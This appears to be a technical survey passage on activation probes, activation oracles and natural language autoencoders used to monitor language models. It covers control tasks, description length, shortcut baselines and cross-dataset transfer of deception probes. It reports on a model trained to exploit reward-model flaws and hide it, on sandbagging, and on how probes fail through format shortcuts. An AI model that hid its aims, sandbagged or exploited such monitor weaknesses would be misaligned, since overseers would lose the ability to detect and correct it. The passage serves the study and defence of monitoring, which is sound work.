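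Adding general text can make an oracle worse at answering questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first trained oracles to reproduce the tokens before an activation, using between 16,000 and three million sequences. They then trained the oracles on questions. On one test, the oracles trained on two or three million sequences ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text, because the later training had not been enough to change this behavior.

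Simple changes to a question's wording also moved their scores by up to ten percentage points. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better conversations, activations from several layers at once and more on-policy data, but predicts the largest gains from a better task on unlabelled text.

Karvonen's oracles give an answer even when they have little evidence, because nothing in their training rewards expressing doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate how much to trust an answer, again using secret words. If an auditor could list the possible words in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. This gave higher accuracy on all four oracles tested and best separated right answers from wrong ones. This method also makes the oracle more like a probe, since the auditor has to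 know what to look for.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder can be trained without questions. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of text. One language model, the verbaliser, describes the activation, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction.

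When training started from ordinary copies of the language model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise text snippets, and first trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of its snippet. The rest of the training needed only text. About 95% of that text resembled the data used to train language models, and the remainder was transcripts from earlier Claude models.

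Training on the summaries produced reconstructions that captured 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount. The descriptions also became more informative, though sometimes only a little. On a set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The writing got worse, and the rate of false claims about the text hardly changed.

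Errors in the descriptions tend to be close to the subject but wrong in the details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

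A reader can check such claims against the passage but can't check a claim about what the model was "thinking" that way, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and look for other evidence. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. Because of this, the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

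The method takes far too much compute to run on all traffic. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens, whereas a linear probe needs one weighted sum per token. The main stage of training also took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs for Gemma-3-27B. For monitoring, these descriptions are more useful for working out what a probe should detect than for replacing the probe.

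### Concepts that hardly occur in the corpus

A tool trained on general text may never learn a concept that the text rarely contains. Anthropic could study this in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. This version of Claude had learned about the flaws from fake research documents and learned to hide that it was exploiting them.

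Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder for this model on ordinary text that did not include the fake documents. An automated investigator given the natural language descriptions could identify why the model misbehaved without seeing the model's training data. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. It didn't improve the investigator's success rate.

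The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already been trained on the fake documents, so it needed general text only to learn how to put activations into words. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, has to learn each feature from its corpus. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions of activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

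Searching a corpus for examples of a concept has the same limit. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) trained a language model to write texts whose activations point in a given direction, such as the direction of a probe. For most of the languages and subject areas held out from training, the model's texts matched the directions better than the best texts found in a corpus of ten million tokens. A developer can check each text by running it through the studied model, but this shows only how well the text matches the direction. If a probe has learned a shortcut instead of the concept, the texts will match the shortcut.

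Suppose that one in every 10,000 everyday chats is a request for help with a cyberattack, and a developer wants 100 real examples. That takes a million chats on average, and almost 1.2 million for a 95% chance of getting at least 100. Someone also has to find them. If a probe screens a million chats, 999,900 of which are harmless, the number of false alarms depends on its false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged chats that are real, if the probe catches all 100 |
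|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues catches 43% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate. With a probe like that, the developer would have to read about 10,000 flagged chats to find 43 real requests, which is one in 234 instead of one in 10,000 without the probe. Finding 100 would mean searching 2.3 million chats and reading about 23,000 of them. The first probe could already recognise those 100 requests, so a second probe trained on them could have the same blind spots.

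Having a language model label every chat doesn't avoid the problem. The dataset of Hollinsworth and colleagues had an overall labeling error rate of 0.74%. If harmless chats were mislabeled at that rate, the training examples would include about 7,400 false positives and at most 100 true ones. For rare concepts, it is usually more practical to generate the positive examples and take only the negative ones from general text.

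### Ordinary text as negatives

General text easily supplies many negatives, which help a little when positives are scarce. Some of these unlabelled "negatives" will be positives, but this does little harm if the concept is rare. If a share ε of them are positives, the average negative moves towards the average positive, and the difference between the two averages shrinks to 1 − ε times its true length but keeps its direction. If one in 10,000 is a positive, the difference shrinks by 0.01%.

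The effect is larger for common concepts. If 20% of the supposed negatives contain the concept, the difference between the averages shrinks by a fifth. In the two-cluster calculation, reducing the error to the length of that difference then takes 56% more examples, 1,600 instead of 1,024. Logistic regression may suffer more, because it gives extra weight to examples that it gets confidently wrong, including positives mislabelled as negatives.

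Hidden positives can also distort a strict threshold. Developers often set thresholds on ordinary chat, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did when they allowed their deception probe to flag 1% of it. In a million chats, that means 10,000 flags, so 100 hidden positives barely affect the threshold. But suppose a developer allows only 50 flags and the probe ranks all 100 positives above every harmless chat. The probe then catches only 50 of the positives, while a lower threshold would have caught all 100 without a false alarm. Before setting a threshold this strict, a developer should read the highest-scoring chats and remove the positives.

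Differences in format between the positives and the negatives are a more serious problem. If the positives are transcripts of AI agents and the negatives are web pages, the easiest way to separate them is by format. In the two-cluster calculation, suppose the concept moves activations by 4 units, as before, and the format moves them by 20 units in a perpendicular direction. With unlimited data, the difference of means has a length of √(4² + 20²), or about 20.4, and mostly reflects the format. When the probe then has to separate harmful from harmless transcripts, the format is the same for both, so the format part of the probe only adds noise. Accuracy is Φ(8/20.4), or about 65%, even with the best threshold. A probe trained on harmless and harmful transcripts would reach 98%.

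More web pages can't fix this mismatch, because the probe is estimating the wrong difference and its estimate is already perfect. Researchers who train other readers of activations face the same mismatch when they move from web text to chats. Karvonen and colleagues took half of their prediction data from conversations, and for the main training stage of their autoencoders for open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took half of the activations from chats. For a monitor of AI agents, the most useful general text would be ordinary agent transcripts with the same tools, layout and length as those it screens.

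## Checks on what a probe has learned from its data

A probe with a held-out AUROC of 0.95 has learned something that predicts the labels, but it may not be the property the developer wanted. The probe may have memorised which label goes with which word, or it may rely on a difference in format, such as that between agent transcripts and web pages. Researchers first developed several of the checks for these errors to study grammar in the small language models of 2018 and 2019, and most of them work for safety probes with some changes.

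### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's good score reflects what the language model encodes or what the probe has learned from a large training set. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. With 39,832 training sentences, a probe could do well just by memorising each word's usual part of speech, for example that "dog" is usually a noun.

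Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might be a preposition wherever it appears. ELMo can't encode these random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word and can only guess for words missing from its training data. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

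| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it also learns almost any tags it is given, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences also raised selectivity, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate fact about every word. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the smaller training sets reduced accuracy a lot.

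Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input, so word identity may be easier to decode there, and the probe may have used it to assign each word its usual tag.

In a control task for whole texts, the random labels have to follow something that recurs in both the training and the test data. If each statement's label came from a separate coin toss, as in the earlier example, every probe would perform at chance on new statements. For statements about cities, the labels could follow the country, so that all sentences that mention China get the same random label.

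*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes learned more than the position of an activation. The probes predict whether copying an activation out of a model's written reasoning will succeed, and copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which keeps the position's success rate but removes any other information. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC than this second control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B, so they had learned more than position.

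Low selectivity only means that we can't tell what the probe used, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. It doesn't show that the model lacks the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag and guess for unknown words.

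*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity contradicted other evidence. Its method gets labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, but the study's other tests pointed to the opposite. Control tasks assume that the probe alone learns the random tags, so it should be able to learn them from any representation. This may not hold when the language model helps produce the labels.

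### Untrained models

A second baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the language model with one that has random weights. This model has learned nothing about language, so any accuracy the probe achieves comes from the input words and the probe's own training.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that a probe trained on all the labelled sentences was only 3 percentage points worse at tagging parts of speech on an untrained network than on the best trained model. The gap was 8 points for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

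When Zhang and Bowman kept only 1% of the probe's training sentences, the probe on the untrained network did much worse, falling below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag regardless of context. On the best trained model, the same cut lowered accuracy by only 2 points for parts of speech and 9 for supertags.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had memorised combinations of neighbouring words. A network with random weights still mixes information about nearby words into each activation, and a large training set contains many of the word combinations in the test set. To check this, they trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from a single activation. Probes trained on the untrained networks' activations did better than those trained on any trained network's.

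Comparing a trained model with an untrained one is more informative when the probe's training set is small. A developer can train probes on both models with several amounts of data and see whether the gap between them widens as the data shrinks. The comparison matters most for properties that are visible in the words. It matters less for truth, because an untrained model contains no information about which country Baghdad is in, so a probe would have to learn each fact from its own training data.

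An untrained baseline can't rule out a shortcut, however. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise types of text, such as code, narrative and instructions, from the activations of Mistral-7B. Their best probe had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 on texts that Mistral had written and GPT-4 had labelled. Probes on a copy of the model with random weights did worse, which the researchers took as a sign that their probes did not rely on spurious correlations. But a trained model also represents punctuation, layout and stock phrases better than an untrained one, so a probe that uses these would also do better on the trained model.

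### Scoring the whole learning curve

Zhang and Bowman's results depend on how much data the probe gets, so a score at a single training size can mislead. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that covers the whole learning curve. The score is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

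Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe, at log₂ 45 or about 5.5 bits per tag. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on these labels and use them to predict the next block. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. They retrain the probe each time the number of labels sent has roughly doubled. The total, called the description length, is

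L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers all later labels yᵢ. A probe that learns quickly predicts most of the labels well and gives a short description. One that reaches the same accuracy only at the end has already paid for many bad predictions.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment of Hewitt and Liang, using a neural network with two hidden layers as the probe.

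| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed 75% more bits to describe them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was never shorter for the random tags. Description length also differed more clearly between trained and untrained models. In a second tagging experiment, replacing ELMo's upper layers with random weights lowered accuracy on its first layer from 97.8% to 95.7% but raised the description length by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

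Description length still depends on how many labels there are to send. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that adding data can therefore reverse a ranking of representations. They plot a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples and call the result a loss-data curve. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to one point on such a curve, and description length to the area under it up to the size of the dataset.

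The two-cluster calculation gives a simple example of a reversal. Suppose representation A has 10 dimensions and its class centres are 2 standard deviations apart, while representation B has 4,096 dimensions and its centres are 4 apart. The earlier formula gives these accuracies on new examples:

| Training examples | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 81% | 64% |
| 320 | 84% | 84% |
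| 3,200 | 84% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 98% |

Probes do better on A with up to about 330 examples, because they have few directions to estimate there. With more examples they do better on B, because its classes overlap less. A researcher with 100 labels would therefore conclude that A represents the property better, while one with 3,000 would conclude that B does.

Whitney and colleagues recommend choosing a target and then measuring how many examples a probe needs to reach it. In this example, A reaches 80% accuracy with about 25 examples and B with about 220. For a target of 90%, B needs about 710, and A never reaches it. Their other measure adds up the loss above the target along the learning curve, so it also reflects how poorly the probe did before reaching the target.

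The same kind of reversal occurred in ELMo. Description length favoured the word vectors with 461 examples but clearly favoured the first layer with 474,838. Reaching a target loss of 0.1 took about 238,000 examples with the first layer and about twice as many with the second, while the word vectors had not reached it when the data ran out. With only 461 examples, the target-based measures show only that more data are needed, which is more useful than a premature ranking.

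None of these scores show whether a probe has learned the intended property or a shortcut. If every dangerous request in a dataset has the same format, a probe can learn the format from a few examples and have an excellent learning curve without having learned to detect danger.

### Whether a difference between two probes is real

When one probe scores 2 points higher than another, the gap may be due to the choice of test examples. McNemar's test checks this using only the examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. Suppose that among 1,000 test examples, the first probe alone is right on 60 and the second alone on 40. The test statistic is (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4, just above the usual cutoff of 3.84. With 250 examples and the same proportions, the statistic would be 1, below the cutoff.

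Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. If the true rates are 6% and 4%, as in this example, a test set of 1,000 examples detects the difference only about half the time. Reaching the conventional 80% power takes about 2,000 examples.

*On the data requirements of probing*, by Zining Zhu and colleagues, proposes a way to choose the size of a probing dataset from a small pilot study. A researcher measures the accuracy gap between two probes in the pilot, then uses a theorem to find a training set large enough that neither probe's accuracy is likely to be off by more than half the gap. The theorem says that, except with probability δ, the accuracy of the trained classifier is within

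√( 2 ln(2F/δ) / n )

of the best possible, where n is the number of training examples and F is the number of classifiers that training could choose from.

The preprint gives the wrong value for F. Its example is a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant, each stored as a 32-bit number with 2³² possible values, and it uses 2³² × 4,097 for F. The correct value is (2³²) to the power 4,097, because each number can take any of its values independently of the others. Two weights with three possible values each, for example, give nine combinations, not six. With δ = 10⁻⁸ and 65,536 examples, the correction raises the bound from 0.039 to 1.67, which is uninformative because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 73 million examples instead of 40,000. The conference poster for *On the data requirements of probing* presents the same procedure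 without this numerical example.

The recommended dataset sizes depend on the same count. In one case, Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy they had damaged by briefly training it on scrambled text. The probes had to detect whether someone had swapped two words in a sentence. For one pilot study, the method's recommended size is 22,263 training examples, but with the corrected count it is about 7.9 million.

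Zhu and colleagues' measurements of statistical power do not use the theorem, so the correction does not affect them. They drew repeated samples from the test data and counted how often McNemar's test found a difference. They always used four times as many training examples as test examples, so the results can't show whether the number of training examples or the number of test examples mattered more.

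| Comparison | Task | Test examples needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT | Swapped words | 256 |
| BERT and GloVe word vectors | Verb tense | More than 1,024; 4,096 were enough |
| Linear probe and small neural network, both on BERT | Swapped words | More than 16,000 |

The first comparison needed 1,024 training examples, far fewer than either recommendation, because the theorem has to hold for any data and any classifier in the set, however unfavourable. In the last comparison, the two probes may be equally good, in which case no amount of data would separate them. The recommendations also vary widely between pilots, because they depend on the square of the gap in the pilot. For BERT and GloVe, they ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples. Repeated sampling from a pilot is a better guide than the theorem, and a researcher can keep adding data until the statistical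 power is high enough.

A larger test set reduces only some of the uncertainty, because the probes would also change with different training examples. Resampling the test examples while keeping the trained probes fixed doesn't measure that variation. Researchers can also measure it by training each probe on several random samples, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did with their ten shuffles.

### Baselines for known shortcuts

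The easiest way to look for a shortcut is to predict the labels from the suspected feature alone. The bag-of-words classifiers described earlier do this for word choice. Text length or the number of special characters can be used directly as a score, without training a classifier.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, 2025) compared several such baselines with a probe on Llama-3.3-70B that was meant to recognise whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from real use. They built the probe from questions such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated, subtracting the average activation over "No" answers from the average over "Yes" answers.

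| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions in the same layer | 0.517 |

Unlike the other two baselines, the random directions test whether an arbitrary direction separates the classes well. If it does, as with the sleeper agents, we can learn little about the probe's direction from a good probe score. Here, a random direction did little better than guessing.

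A fair comparison allows as many tries for the random baseline as for the probe. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe on each of 80 layers and picked the best one using the same test set on which they report the AUROC of 0.816. They drew random directions only for the chosen layer. The probe's extra tries are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but they could matter for a gap of a few hundredths.

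Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe detects meaningful features rather than relying on spurious correlations, but the baselines support only the narrower conclusion that neither length nor special characters alone can explain the score. When they read the prompts with the highest and lowest scores, they found that those classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. The probe also gave test-like scores to real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems. It may partly detect what benchmark questions look like, which is a reasonable clue that a prompt is a test but would not help identify a realistic test.

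A high baseline score shows that a shortcut exists, but the probe may not use it. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, a bag-of-words classifier did well on the generated messages, yet the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

### Pairs and duplicates

Researchers can also use minimal pairs to test a probe trained on other data. They change one suspected feature, such as the layout, leave the rest of the text alone, and check whether the probe's score changes. This is stronger evidence than a baseline because it shows what the probe itself responds to, but someone has to suspect the feature first.

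Duplicates cause a different error by letting a probe score well on the test through memorisation. Suppose 30% of the test texts have a near copy in the training set. A probe that has memorised the training set and guesses on everything else gets all of the copies and half of the rest right. It scores 65% without having learned the concept. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are an extreme case, since a probe can score well on them only because the same words appear in training and testing.

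Removing exact copies from generated data is not enough, as Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam data showed, because similar texts can still end up in both the training and test sets. It is safer to group texts by what they share, such as the scenario, template or original request, and put each whole group in one set or the other. Both members of a minimal pair should also go in the same set. Wu and Wei went further and split their truth data by relation.

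### Testing on data built another way

Splitting a dataset more carefully can't reveal a shortcut that is present throughout it. Finding such a shortcut requires testing the probe on data built by a different method, with different prompts, formats and sources.

In a 2026 transfer test, an experimenter used three datasets from the deception study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: role-playing dialogues, conversations about insider trading, and examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to test questions. The experimenter trained a linear probe on each dataset for each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, then tested it on held-out examples from that dataset and on the other two datasets.

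When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. When they were tested on a different dataset, the mean across 30 tests was 0.468, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The worst results came from the five tests of probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. These probes usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Even without these five tests, the mean was only about 0.52.

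Reversing the sign of the scores would turn 0.157 into 0.843, but a developer would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that the sign is wrong, and it would be simpler to train a new probe on those examples.

The results don't refute the high AUROCs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for Llama-3.3-70B, because the five small models read replies that the 70B model had written. All of the text was therefore off-policy, and a small model may not represent the larger one's deception. The sandbagging data also seem to contain a shortcut. A probe trained and tested on sandbagging reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 even on the model with 1 billion parameters. A later analysis found that whether a question came from a benchmark of dangerous knowledge or one of general knowledge predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, though nobody has shown whether the probes use this.

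### A fixed template and the choice of tokens

The role-playing dialogues are free-form, while the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers with reasoning and formatting tags. To test whether this difference explained the reversed scores, the experimenter replaced each sandbagging reply with the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the chosen answer. The experimenter trained the probes on 287 role-playing dialogues and tested them on 912 sandbagging replies. One probe averaged the activations over the whole reply, and another over only the last four tokens. The table gives their AUROCs on Llama-3.2-3B, which the experimenter had not used to design the follow-up.

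| Tokens averaged | Original replies | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. Correcting an error in how the code split some training dialogues changed the difference to 0.395.

The same edit therefore helped one probe and hurt the other, so interpreting an AUROC on new data requires knowing which tokens the probe averaged. The test doesn't show that format caused the reversal, because the template also removed the model's reasoning and the labels described the original replies. In earlier tests, removing only the tags had not helped. On Gemma-2-9b, the template made almost no difference to the probe that averaged the whole reply, so the size of the effect also depends on the model.

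### Why more data from the same source doesn't help

The two-cluster calculation shows how a shortcut can reverse a probe's scores. Suppose deception moves activations 2 units along one direction, and a particular format moves them 3 units along a perpendicular direction. In the training data, every deceptive reply has the format. The table gives the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe with 4,096 dimensions on three kinds of new data: data from the same source, data with the same format for both classes, and data where the honest replies have the format instead.

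| Training examples | Same source | Same format for both classes | Format on honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

As with the web pages and agent transcripts, more data only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. The probe gets better on its own source and worse on the data where the format is reversed, so a developer who looks only at the first column would see steady improvement.

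If format and deception always occur together in the training data, the labels for "deceptive" and "has this format" are identical. A more flexible probe or a better training method doesn't solve this problem, because any probe that fits one set of labels fits the other equally well.

Examples that break the link are much more useful. If the honest replies have the format in a quarter of the training data and the deceptive replies have it in the rest, the average difference in format falls from 3 units to 1.5. With unlimited data, the AUROC in the last column then rises from 0.16 to 0.44. If the split is even, format cancels out and the AUROC is 0.92 on all three kinds of data. This is down from 0.99 on data from the original source, so a better probe can have a lower held-out score. The mixture von Klinski and colleagues used for their lie detectors works this way, and FIBS balances transcript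 length between its classes for the same reason.

### Keeping only the directions that transfer

A developer who can't collect such examples can instead try to remove the directions that carry the shortcut. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in their ICML workshop paper, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained on the role-playing dialogues and tested on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, Report and Confirm.

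They first found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. For each of the three test datasets, a probe trained on that dataset using only these directions reached an AUROC of at least 0.869. The directions therefore contained enough information, but the role-playing probe had weighted them in a way that didn't transfer.

Yoo and Skapars then looked for a smaller set of directions that did. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the direction that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. They still fitted the probe's weights on role-playing data alone, and they measured its AUROC on examples they had not used to choose directions. On average, 8 to 15 directions were enough.

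This method needs labels from the new dataset, so it shows what is possible but doesn't solve the developer's problem. In a version without those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values along each direction, describe the contrast, and rate from 1 to 10 how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 directions that were rated 6, the highest rating given, in two separate runs.

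| Role-playing probe | Insider trading, Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Directions chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| For comparison: probe trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap to the labelled choice on Report but only 25% on sandbagging. On Confirm, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little to improve. Simpler rules did worse on the two harder datasets. Choosing the directions with the most variation fell far short of the labelled choice. Choosing those that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily did no better than using all of them, which fits the idea that the probe relied most on features specific to role-playing.

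The ordinary probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, much higher than the 0.157 in the transfer test, although both tests used role-playing data and the same model. Yoo and Skapars read layer 15, which had transferred best between datasets in earlier work, while the transfer test read an earlier layer, 27.5% of the way through the model. The two tests also scaled the activations differently. Part of the failure across datasets may therefore come from the choice of layer and scaling, which a developer could improve without new data. But finding the layer that transfers best requires labelled data from more than one source, and the evidence for this fix so far covers only one model and one training dataset.
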